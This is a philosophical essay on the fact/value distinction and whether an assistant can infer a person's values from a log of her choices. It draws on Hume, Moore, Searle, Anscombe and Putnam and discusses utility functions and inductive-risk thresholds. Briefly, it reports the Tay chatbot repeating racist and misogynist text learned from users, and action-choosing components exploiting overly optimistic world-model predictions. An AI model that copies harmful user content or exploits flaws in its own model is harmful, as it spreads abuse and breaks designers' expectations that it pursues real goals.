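# Facts, values, and whether a person's values can be recorded from their behaviour

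## What counts as a fact, a value and a record of choices

The distinction between facts and values separates claims about how things are from claims about what is good or what someone ought to do. Philosophers have argued over it at least since 1739, when David Hume asked how writers get from "is" to "ought". It also matters to people who build intelligent systems, because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs to predict the results of its possible actions and to know which results the person would prefer. Observing the world can supply the predictions. To learn the preferences, some designers propose to log what the person does, buys, says and selects over weeks or months, and to infer from the log what she values.

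### Fact claims and value claims

A fact claim is a statement about how things are, which evidence can support or refute. A value claim is a statement that something is good, bad or better than something else, or that it ought to be done. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, illustrates the difference with a picture frame. "This picture has a wooden frame" is a fact claim, and "The wooden frame of the picture looks good" is a value claim. A false statement about the picture, such as "The frame is steel", is still a fact claim, because anyone can refute it by looking at the frame.

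Steinert further divides value claims into evaluative claims, which concern quality, merit or worth, and deontic claims, which concern what someone is supposed to do, as in "You should not kill". Neither kind has to be moral. Praise for a picture frame is aesthetic, and the "should" in advice about which screwdriver to use is not a moral one. Most everyday choices, such as those about groceries, routes and television, also have little to do with morality, so anyone who studies records of choices will deal mostly with non-moral values.

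Some statements are hard to classify as fact or value. Humanities LibreTexts' *A Word About Values*, an open textbook page, counts "This is a sharp knife" as descriptive and "This knife is a very useful kitchen tool" as a statement about values. But if a cook tries the knife on tomatoes, onions and bread and it cuts them all well, that is evidence that the knife is useful for those jobs. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work Steinert discusses, holds that nothing is good without qualification. A thing is good *as* something, and by comparison with other things of its kind. A computer from 2000, for example, may be good compared with the machines of the 1990s and poor compared with those of 2019. On her view, once people have agreed which jobs a kitchen knife is for, they can test much of the claim that it is useful. Testing the knife can't settle which jobs matter, though.

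### Two senses of "value"

The word "value" once had a fairly narrow meaning, the worth of a thing, usually in money. Frankena (1967), in *Value and Valuation*, traces its spread from economics through nineteenth-century German philosophy into the social sciences and everyday speech, and complains that people now use it in a "confused and confusing" way. The main source of confusion is that "values" can mean either things that are good or what a person or a group cares about or thinks good, as in "her values" or "American values". Frankena suspects that the second usage rests on a hidden assumption that nothing really has objective value and that to be good is only to be thought good. That may be right, but it is a philosophical position that needs an argument, and using one word for both meanings is not an argument for it.

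In the second sense, a person's values are facts about that person. LibreTexts classes "Ann believes that freedom of speech is important" as a descriptive statement, alongside the statement that Mozart and Beethoven are composers, and "Freedom of speech should be protected" as a statement about values. A researcher can check the first statement by asking Ann, reading her letters, or watching what she does when a speaker she detests comes to town. This evidence could establish beyond doubt that Ann cares about free speech without settling whether anyone ought to protect it. In the same way, a biographer can show that a general prized glory above his soldiers' lives and still think the general was wrong.

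A record of behaviour can therefore bear directly only on values in the second sense. A value profile is a summary of what a person values, either inferred from a record or supplied by the person, and each line of it is a fact claim about that person. Valuing something here means caring about it and endorsing that care, which is more than wanting or choosing it. Some writers use a broader definition. According to Frankena, John Dewey distinguished prizing a thing from appraising it, and seems to have regarded mere liking as a form of valuing. A preference requires even less, only that a person ranks one option over another.

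### A model that predicts and a function that ranks

A simple decision-making system can keep facts and values in separate components. The world model handles the facts. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, describe its core task: given the current state of an environment and an action, it predicts the state that comes next. The utility function handles the ranking. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that better-liked outcomes get higher numbers, and in machine learning it usually goes by the name of reward function. To choose, the system takes each available action *a*, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *s* by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

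$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

It then takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities *P* come from the world model and the utilities *U* from the utility function.

Suppose a route planner chooses between a motorway, which takes 30 minutes when clear and 60 in a jam, and a back road, which always takes 40. The utility of a trip is minus its length in minutes. If the chance of a jam is 20 per cent, the motorway has an expected utility of −36 and the back road −40, so the planner picks the motorway. A change in the facts can reverse this choice. If the chance of a jam rises to 50 per cent, the motorway falls to −45 and the planner switches to the back road. A change in values can also reverse it. If the chance of a jam stays at 20 per cent but the driver would miss a train after a 60-minute trip, so that such a trip is worth −100, the motorway falls to −44 and the planner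 again switches to the back road.

Designers like this arrangement because the probabilities and utilities need different kinds of correction. Traffic data can improve the probabilities for every driver who uses the planner. Utilities differ between drivers, and traffic counts alone cannot show that a driver is wrong to mind missing the train.

Keeping the components apart also protects the forecasts. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) writes the probability of a whole run of actions and states as a product, with one pair of factors for each step *k*:

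$$\prod_{k} p_{\pi}(a_k \mid s_k)\; p_{\mu}(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$$

The first factor is the agent's tendency to take a given action in a given state. The second is the world's response. According to the survey, when engineers train both together as a single model, the model may generate overly optimistic states that its action-choosing part then exploits, and real-world performance may suffer. Training them separately avoids this, but engineers still have to control the world model's errors and coordinate the two parts. The utility function is not in the formula, but it influences the first factor because engineers train the agent to choose actions that earn high reward. An outside observer would see the actions and some of the states, but never the reward numbers.

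The split also helps engineers find faults. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable. An engineer who can inspect prediction and evaluation separately can tell a wrong forecast from an unsafe selection. *Search or Scoring* (2026) gives a measured example from planners that work with images of simulated robot tasks. Such a planner predicts the image an action would lead to and then scores the prediction. In one setting, the researchers applied the scoring rule to the image the simulator actually reached, and it separated successes from failures with a value of 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they applied the rule to the model's prediction of that same image, the value was only 0.54. The fault was in the forecast, but an engineer who saw only the failed runs might well have rewritten the scoring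 rule. Across four environments and three world models, the type of failure varied with both.

Testing the parts has limits. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) uses "world model" in a broader sense, with the reward as one component, and calls for separate measures of each component. It still treats an agent's performance in the real world as the gold standard, though it concedes that this overall test shows little about which component failed.

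None of this determines what the utility function should contain. Unlike a board game, a household assistant has no rules that define the score. A log of the person's choices is one possible substitute.

### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list that he or his wife has written. A detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up with the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes the passage in full.

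The shopping list and the detective's record differ in where the mistake lies when they don't match what the man bought. Suppose butter is on the shopping list and the man comes home with margarine. Then, in Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and he cannot correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the detective wrote "butter" and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

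Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The term refers to which side has to change when a representation and the world disagree. The detective's record has to be changed to fit what happens, while an order or an intention is carried out by making what happens fit it. A world model is like the detective's record, since engineers correct it when its predictions fail. A utility function is closer to the shopping list, since the system responds to outcomes that score badly by trying to bring about different outcomes, without changing the scores.

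Many philosophers have gone further and used direction of fit to define belief and desire, so that beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires, but this definition is hard to make precise. Michael Smith tried to do so by saying that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to persist and to move the person to act. Sobel and Copp (2001) give counterexamples to both claims in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure that it will stay dry, so his belief persists despite a perception to the contrary. A football fan wants her team to win, but her desire disappears as soon as the team starts losing. Saying instead that a belief disappears when the person comes to *believe* the contrary does not help, because the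 definition then relies on the notion of belief, which it was meant to explain.

Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, finds a deeper asymmetry between beliefs and desires. A false belief has failed by its own standard, but it would be petulant to say that last year's jeans have failed because they no longer fit someone who wants them to. Frost and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agree that Anscombe was not offering a theory of beliefs and desires in this passage. Frost reads her contrast as one between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance. These objections count against direction of fit as a theory of mind, but not against Anscombe's example of the two pieces of paper. The term is therefore safe to use only as a rule about where to make the correction.

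Other cases of Anscombe's show how much a detective could miss. In one, which Frost recalls, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He comes home without it, though he has made no mistake in performance. The detective, who records only purchases, has nothing to write down. In another case, someone thinks "Now I press Button A" but presses Button B. An observer would correctly record B but miss that the person meant to press A.

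The wording of a record also matters, because a single action fits many descriptions and is usually intentional under only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a man at a pump, who may be moving his arm, pumping water, clicking out a steady rhythm and casting a funny shadow on a rock. All four descriptions can be true while only the first two describe what he intends to do. The detective has to choose a description too, and "margarine", "the cheapest spread" and "the tub nearest the till" could all be accurate entries for one purchase.

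Filling in a utility function from a log amounts to using the detective's record as a shopping list. Suppose the man meant to buy butter but picked up margarine by mistake, and a delivery service now uses the record to fill his orders. The record is accurate, but the service brings him margarine every week when it should be working from his original list. The question is whether anyone can reconstruct that list from the record, and how they would know they had succeeded. Even a perfect reconstruction would establish only what the man set out to buy. That butter was worth buying is a value claim in the first sense, which neither the record nor the list can establish.

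### Maya's log

A choice log is a dated record of what a person did, bought, said or selected. An invented one will serve as the detective's record. It covers six weeks in the life of a woman called Maya, including 30 working days, and it has no entries for her reasons:

- Maya drove to work on 26 of the 30 days.
- She visited her father every Sunday.
- She watched 70 minutes of short videos on most nights.
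- When she bought eggs, she bought the cheapest ones.
- She gave money to flood relief monthly.

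## Whether a value conclusion can follow from facts alone

Every line of Maya's log is a factual claim. But an assistant that shops for her needs instructions, and an instruction rests on a claim about what the assistant ought to do. If the log alone could establish that claim, the assistant's designer would need nothing else to write the instructions.

### Hume's observation

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complains that writers on morality start by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, then move without notice from statements with "is" to statements with "ought". Hume thinks they owe their readers a reason for this move, because "ought" expresses a new relation. It seems "altogether inconceivable" to him that this relation could be deduced from statements so different from it.

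Hume's law is the claim that no valid argument runs from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) gives the example that "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X". To make the argument valid, a believer has to add the moral principle "If God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X".

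The added principle may be true, but the believer has to defend it separately. On Pigden's reading, Hume relied on a general belief about logic, that a valid conclusion contains nothing that the premises lack. By the same rule, nobody can deduce anything about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs. So the gap between "is" and "ought" is not evidence that values are unreal or that value claims cannot be true.

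A definition can sometimes fill the gap between premises and a conclusion. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". This inference is not valid by its form alone, but it becomes valid once someone adds that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. Hume seems to have thought that a definition could do the same for morality. He writes that you will find no vice in a murder, however you examine it, until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. If that definition were correct, anyone who could measure the approval of suitably placed spectators could deduce what is virtuous. Pigden rejects it because a well-informed and impartial person could approve of something that is not a virtue.

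### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked all such definitions with a single argument. Here it is applied to the definition that would suit the designer of a choice log best:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "preferred".
2. Then the question "People prefer this, but is it good?" means the same as "People prefer this, but do they prefer it?", and anyone who seriously asks it has misunderstood the words.
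3. But people who understand both words perfectly well can seriously ask whether something they prefer is good.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as "preferred".

Replacing "preferred" with "pleasant" or "commanded by God" gives the same result. The argument works equally well for "right" and "ought", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out. The entry also reports that some views in ethics still rest on the argument, while other philosophers dismiss it as a crude fallacy.

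The critics have a good case against Moore's next step, his conclusion that goodness is distinct from every natural property. Two terms can name the same property even if no one could discover this by reflection. A person who knows the words "water" and "H₂O" but no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. An open question therefore shows at most that two terms differ in meaning. Pigden accepts that "good" has no natural synonym, but says that Moore's further step needs a "naive and dubious Platonism". The third premise is also open to doubt, since some correct definitions are far from obvious, and a question can feel open to someone who has not worked out the definition.

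Goodness might turn out to be the satisfaction of preferences, as water turned out to be H₂O. Chemists established what water is by experiment, but the designer cannot use Maya's log to establish what goodness is, because the log would be the same whether or not goodness was the satisfaction of preferences. The designer would need an argument from outside the log. Pigden counts such an identity as a moral claim, and anyone who uses it in an argument has added a normative premise.

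### Prior's disjunction

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in 1949 and attacked it in 1960. His best-known counterexample starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because "p" always entails "p or q".

Hume's law, that no value claim follows from facts alone, seems to fail whether the sentence "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." is a value claim or a fact claim. The sentence follows from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, so if it is a value claim, a value claim has followed from a fact. If it is a fact claim, then it and another fact claim, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", together entail the value claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

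Pigden replies that the validity of Prior's argument does not depend on the "ought" in its conclusion. Replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" leaves the argument just as valid. He proves that in standard logic one can replace any predicate that appears in a valid conclusion but not in the premises in this way. Since one could also replace "ought" with "ought not", the "ought" gives no guidance. The proof is limited because it treats "ought" as an ordinary predicate, whereas many logicians treat it as an operator with its own logical rules.

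Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, avoids this restriction. Gillian Russell's models contain a set of possible worlds, one of them actual, and a smaller set of "superb" worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb world. A norm-shift changes which worlds count as superb and leaves the facts within every world alone. A sentence is normative if some norm-shift can turn it from true to false. For a set of non-normative premises Γ and a normative conclusion φ, Russell proves:

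$$\Gamma \nvDash \varphi \;\text{ unless every norm-shift of every model of } \Gamma \text{ is a model of } \varphi$$

Suppose the premises Γ are true in some model, and a norm-shift of that model makes the conclusion φ false. Because Γ is not normative, it stays true after the shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

On this definition, Prior's "either-or" sentence is normative. When tea-drinking is common, the sentence stays true whatever the ideals are, so the argument falls under the "unless" clause. When someone uses the sentence as a premise along with the denial that tea-drinking is common, one premise is already normative, so the "ought" does not follow from facts alone.

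The "unless" clause also covers a more useful case, which the philosopher George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "Maya cannot visit her father today" entails "It is false that Maya ought to visit her father today". Facts can therefore rule out options, but they do not determine which of the remaining options ought to be chosen.

Russell's proof assumes that the ideals can vary while the facts stay the same. Someone who thinks that facts about preference determine what is ideal would deny this, and would need to defend the identity that Moore's argument left open. Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, calls it a major contribution to metaethics and the philosophy of logic.

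### Searle's promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offers a counterexample with an "ought" that is far from idle:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So he made Smith a promise.
3. In promising, he took on an obligation to pay.
4. He therefore has that obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle gets from the words to the promise by adding only facts about English and the occasion, for example that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. The other steps rely on definitions, such as that to promise is to place oneself under an obligation, and on the condition that other things are equal. Some critics replied that this condition hides a value judgement, because a more urgent duty might outweigh the promise. Searle answers by moving the condition into the conclusion, which then states that Jones ought to pay, other things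 being equal. Pigden grants that this would still be a substantive moral conclusion, so the objection does not defeat the argument.

A better objection concerns the institution of promising. Flew (1964) argues in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* that an outsider could report that Jones did what a community calls promising without endorsing its norm that promises should be kept. But a speaker who uses the word "promise" without reservation accepts the institution, and with it the norm. Pigden, developing a reply by the philosopher R. M. Hare, cites William Godwin, who understood promises but denied in 1793 that they create duties. Godwin argued that if the promised act is just, one should do it anyway, and if it is unjust, one should not do it.

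Pigden then makes a parallel argument about duelling. Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of deceit, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Under the rules of duelling, Winchilsea ought to have fought or apologised, but few people today would conclude that he had a moral duty to do either. Searle objected that obligation requires consent, which Winchilsea had not given. But many people recognise duties they never agreed to, such as duties to their parents.

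Searle's facts and definitions establish only that Jones ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, one also needs the premise that people morally ought to do what those rules require. This premise is easy to overlook because almost everyone accepts it.

### From the log to an instruction

When Maya buys eggs, she takes the cheapest box. Let A be that box and B a dearer one. A designer might argue:

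1. Maya chose A over B.
2. So she prefers A to B.
3. So the system ought to bring about A.

The step from 1 to 2 needs a rationality model, an assumption about how Maya's preferences produce her choices. That assumption is a factual claim, though it may be false. The step from 2 to 3 is missing a normative premise, something like "The system ought to bring about what Maya prefers." Engineers who install her inferred preferences as the system's utility function act on this premise even if nobody has written it down.

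Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, find the same gap in proposals for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. They call the error the "naturalistic fallacy", which is Moore's phrase, but they mean the inference that Hume criticised. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users and repeated their racism and misogyny until Microsoft shut it down. Microsoft needed to justify its decision to let Tay copy strangers, but Tay itself is not a very good example of faulty inference, because a program that copies sentences draws no conclusion about what it ought to write.

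Kim and colleagues are more convincing on the Moral Machine, an MIT website that collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Researchers used the answers to infer how much weight respondents gave to, for example, a young person's life compared with an old person's. Kim and colleagues accept the result as a summary of what people in different cultures prefer, but object to a carmaker treating it as ethics. Suppose people in some country give less weight to the lives of a racial minority. Designers who copy that weight build the bias into their cars. If they leave race out of the dilemmas, they make an ethical choice that didn't come from the survey, and they no longer describe the culture's preferences accurately.

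A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Careful selection of the examples can hide the problem. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, whom its designers had chosen using their own ethical judgement. On a crowded New York pavement, it might have learned to jostle people instead.

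### Joining principles to observations

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose that ethical principles supply a condition an action must meet, and that observation shows whether the condition holds. They state the conditions in quantified modal logic, which has symbols for "every" and "some" and for what is possible. Under generalization, one of their three principles, anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must take them to justify it for everybody to whom they apply. She must therefore be able to rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them.

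Consider an ambulance driver, or the person who designs the software for a driverless ambulance. Call this agent *a*. The plan is to use the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. Let *C(x)* mean that *x*'s ambulance can arrive sooner with siren and lights, and *A(x)* that *x* will use them. The arrow in *C(x)* ⇒ₓ *A(x)* means that *x* regards the first as justifying the second. In a version simplified to one ambulance per agent, the plan is ethical only if:

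$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So *a* must be able to rationally believe that every ambulance could follow the plan while the siren still got *a*'s own ambulance there sooner. Under that plan, ambulances would sound their sirens on every trip, even with no patient and no hurry. Researchers can study how motorists would react. If most would start to ignore sirens, the formula is false and the plan is unethical.

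Popular opinion can matter in this scheme, but only as evidence. Where drivers think it wrong to pull out without waiting for a gap, nobody expects a car to do so. Pulling out is therefore more likely to cause a crash, so a driverless car should wait.

The scheme still relies on an explicit normative premise. Kim and colleagues base their principles on the idea that what counts as a good reason does not depend on who has it, but they do not try to defend this approach to ethics in detail. Someone who rejects the generalization principle has no reason to care whether the formula is true. The result also depends on how one describes the plan. For example, a plan to use the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass.

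### Which choices should count

The three learning methods considered in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) do not remove the need for such principles. If a system imitates a moral expert, someone must decide who the expert is. If it infers values from many people's behaviour, someone must decide whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths and fundamentalists. Designers who select the most moral agents from simulated societies must decide what makes one agent more moral than another.

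Gabriel argues that AI cannot become ethical "just by learning from people's existing choices", because people can be mistaken both in what they do and in what they believe. More data of the same kind would not help, because nobody can tell from the data alone which parts of it should count. Even for Maya alone, somebody has to decide whether a week when she was ill should count as much as any other. AI could still learn from choices once someone has answered the moral questions. Gabriel hopes to answer them by finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse, without first identifying the true moral theory.

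### Hanson's three kinds of fact

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the division between facts and values is a mistake. In *Values Are Facts*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he describes three kinds of value that are also facts: the utilities that best fit what a creature does, those that best fit its attitudes towards actions, such as approval, and those that best fit what a community approves and disapproves of. Hanson argues that because these facts are connected to many others, people can learn about their values from their own past actions, from what people in other places and periods have approved of, and from the biological and cultural history of their minds, as well as from intuition.

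This is a good argument for treating a value profile as an ordinary empirical claim. If nearly all people who resemble Maya in other ways care about their parents, that is some evidence that she does too. But, as one commenter on the post objects, facts about what a person or group cares about are not facts about what is really valuable. The same applies to community norms, such as the rules of duelling. Wellington's circle may in fact have thought Winchilsea should fight, but one can still ask whether he should have.

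Hanson replies that he does not know what "true real values" beyond his three kinds could be, and that talk of what is actually good seems to him like one more attitude. That is a theory of what value claims mean, and it needs its own defence. Even if it is correct, it does not solve the designer's problem. Maya might watch videos every night, disapprove of doing so, and live among people who see no harm in it. All three would be facts about value in Hanson's sense, but they do not determine which one the assistant should follow.

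### Adopting the premise openly

A defender of the log can accept all of this and simply state a normative premise, such as "respect what people want for their own lives". The argument then becomes:

1. Other things being equal, the assistant ought to respect what people want for their own lives.
2. Which eggs Maya buys is a matter for her own life.
3. Maya wants the cheapest eggs.
4. So, other things being equal, the assistant ought to buy the cheapest eggs.

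This is a good reply. It does not violate Hume's law, because its first premise is normative, and it properly uses the log as evidence for the third. Similarly, a doctor's duty to relieve pain does not come from an examination, but a doctor who accepts the duty has to examine the patient to find out where it hurts. The first premise is also much narrower than the one Kim and colleagues reject, since it covers only matters of a person's own life, which excludes keeping slaves. It resembles their principle of respect for autonomy, although that principle mainly forbids interfering with other people's plans and does not require anyone to help with them.

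Writing the premises down lets people dispute them one at a time. A critic might say that Maya's choice of eggs is not only her own business, because of how the hens are treated, or that her Sunday visits concern her father as much as her. She might also have bought cheap eggs only because money was short that month.

The word "want" is also ambiguous. If Maya wants whatever she chooses, then her watching 70 minutes of short videos on most nights is a reason for the assistant to queue more of them. But if she wants only what she endorses, the assistant needs to know what she thinks of those evenings, and the number of minutes she watched is weak evidence of that.

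## Claims that mix fact and value

Anyone who applies Hume's law to an argument first has to identify its factual premises. This is easy with Maya's log, because "She visited her father every Sunday" contains neither praise nor blame. But people seldom describe one another so neutrally. A friend who had watched Maya for the same six weeks might call her devoted to her father, stingy about eggs and generous to strangers. Each of these words describes something about Maya and also evaluates it. A designer who wants to keep facts and values apart has to decide how to classify such words.

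### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call a word thick if it describes and evaluates at once. "Good" and "ought" are thin because they evaluate a thing but describe very little about it. The standard example of a thick term is "cruel". Putnam (2002) points out in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that a parent who hears that her child's teacher is very cruel has heard a criticism of him, and nobody needs to add that he is not a good man. But a historian can also use the word simply to explain what happened, as in writing that the cruelties of a regime provoked several rebellions.

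Whole sentences can also mix fact and value. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, discusses "The United States is a violent country". A sociologist might count murders per head and reported cases of domestic violence, and find that the country ranks above most comparable ones. Someone else might hear the sentence as a condemnation. Dupré argues that the sentence itself is not clearly factual or evaluative, even if the statistics can be separated from the judgement that they are bad, which a person who admires rugged independence could reject.

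Scientists can try to make such claims factual by defining their terms. If psychologists define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, anyone can check whether "Sam is a violent little boy" is true. Dupré replies that such a definition is useful only because people care about violence. A high violence score for a place gives politicians a reason to control weapons and other people a reason not to move there, but only if they know that the score is high and that a high score is bad.

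This explains well why people choose one definition over another, but it does not make the resulting count a value judgement. Two observers who disagree about rough play can still use the five-act rule and agree on Sam's score. The value judgement was made when someone wrote the rule and had to decide whether a shove during a game is an act of aggression. Such decisions can matter a great deal. Dupré recalls that, until fairly recently, people thought it conceptually impossible for a man to rape his wife, because they assumed a wife had no rights against her husband. A researcher who used that definition would have left out rapes within marriage, however carefully she counted.

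### Whether the description can stand alone

Some philosophers think that a thick term is simply a description with an attitude attached. On this view, "cruel" means something like "causes deep suffering", plus disapproval. Putnam and the philosopher John McDowell argue against it roughly as follows:

1. If "cruel" were a description plus an attitude, there would be a description that picked out the cruel acts without relying on the attitude.
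2. Someone who had only that description could apply "cruel" correctly to new cases without understanding what people find bad about cruelty.
3. But nobody could do this, because what makes a new case similar to the old ones is its evaluative point.
4. So "cruel" is not a description plus an attitude.

Putnam supports the third premise with counterexamples. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop him from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Defining cruelty in terms of "suffering" instead of "pain" is more accurate, but only because "suffering" is itself partly evaluative. Similarly, a person who took "brave" to mean "not afraid to risk life and limb" could not tell bravery from rashness.

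Two defenders of the split, R. M. Hare and John Mackie, sometimes treated thick terms as plain descriptions. Hare's example was a boy who hits a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher calls this rude, the boy grins and agrees. Hare concluded that one can call an act rude without thinking badly of it. Putnam replies that the boy may think rudeness counts against an act but that the spitting outweighed it. That is why "It is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying and "It is sometimes right to go to a restaurant" is not. Mackie regarded an act's cruelty as a natural fact, such as causing pain for fun, and its wrongness as something further. That description fits his example but does not cover the other cases.

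Hare also held that a word is truly evaluative only if it motivates anyone who uses it sincerely. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Putnam quotes, calls this requirement unreasonable, because bored or despairing people often do not want what they judge to be good.

The defenders do better to question how much the counterexamples matter. People can recognise a face without being able to describe it, so being unable to define "cruel" in words does not prove that it has no descriptive part. A program trained on thousands of acts that people had labelled cruel or not cruel might classify many new ones correctly without understanding why cruelty is bad. But the program would be predicting the labellers' evaluations, so its success would not show that the labellers were responding to a feature that can be identified without reference to anyone's values. McDowell doubts that such a feature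 can always be found.

Putnam himself claims only that a skilled user of "cruel" must be able to take up the relevant point of view "at least in imagination", not that she must share it. A historian can therefore learn what a past royal court considered impertinent, and report accurately who was impertinent, even if she thinks its whole code of manners was absurd.

### What Putnam rejects and what he keeps

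Putnam has complained that readers wrongly take him to mean that "there is no difference between facts and values". He accepts a distinction between them but rejects a dichotomy. A distinction is useful in some contexts and need not apply to every case, whereas a dichotomy, as he uses the word, is supposed to place every meaningful statement on one side or the other, with deep philosophical consequences. He compares moral judgements with chemical ones. It is often useful to separate chemical judgements from the rest, but nobody concludes that all the others are of a single kind or are beyond rational argument.

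He argues from history that the dichotomy relied on a poor theory of facts. The logical positivists, who dominated the philosophy of science in the early twentieth century, at first counted as factual only what observation could certify. This test excluded both ethics and statements about electrons. To include statements about electrons, the positivists relaxed the test and judged whole theories by how well they predicted experience, but they then had no clear account of what made a single statement factual. This undermines their reason for the dichotomy, though other philosophers have since defended it on other grounds.

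Putnam adds that science itself depends on values such as simplicity and coherence, which scientists use to choose between theories that fit the same data. This matters less to the designer of an assistant, because a preference for simple theories concerns how to describe the world correctly and doesn't depend on what Maya wants. A more serious difficulty arises when someone has to act on a theory that may be false.

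### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist needs stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk.

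Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that the consequences of being wrong about a hypothesis depend on how people use it. If a buckle fails in a classroom, the wearer's trousers fall down, but if it fails on a mountain, the wearer may fall to his death. A scientist who declares the buckles safe can't know which of these outcomes she is risking. She could instead report the probability that a buckle will fail and let each user decide what to do.

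Philosophers often credit Jeffrey with the view that reporting probabilities would keep values out of science. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) denies that Jeffrey held this view, pointing out that he saw great practical difficulties in reaching a probability without making value judgements. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct. This objection goes too far if it means that every degree of belief requires another belief about it. But other people will rely on a published probability, and someone has to decide when it is good enough to publish.

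Heather Douglas strengthened the objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous changes on slides of liver tissue were tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm about dioxin more likely, while leaving them out makes missing a real danger more likely. Either choice affects the probability that the scientist later reports.

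A simple calculation shows what Jeffrey's division of labour can achieve. Suppose an assistant checks appeals for flood relief before Maya gives money, and flags those that may be fraudulent. Let *p* be the probability that an appeal is fraudulent. A false alarm, or false positive, costs C_FP, perhaps because honest relief workers get their money late. A miss, or false negative, costs C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_FP and staying silent has an expected cost of *p*C_FN. The assistant should flag the appeal when flagging costs less:

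$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Only the ratio matters. An appeal with a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent would get through at the first threshold but not at the second, although the evidence is the same. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because that is the software's default has treated the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

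In the formula, the threshold reflects how bad each kind of error is and *p* reflects the evidence, but *p* may also contain judgements about how bad the errors are. Suppose the people who labelled the training data marked every doubtful appeal as fraudulent because they thought misses were much worse than false alarms. The program would learn to give such appeals a high probability of fraud. If the designer then set the threshold at 0.1 for the same reason, the system would count the harm of a miss twice.

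### Winsberg's argument about packaging values

If experts cannot avoid value judgements, the people they serve could tell them which values to use, or the experts could list their own values for others to inspect. Winsberg argues that neither proposal can work completely, because nobody can fully spell out values for someone else to apply or inspect.

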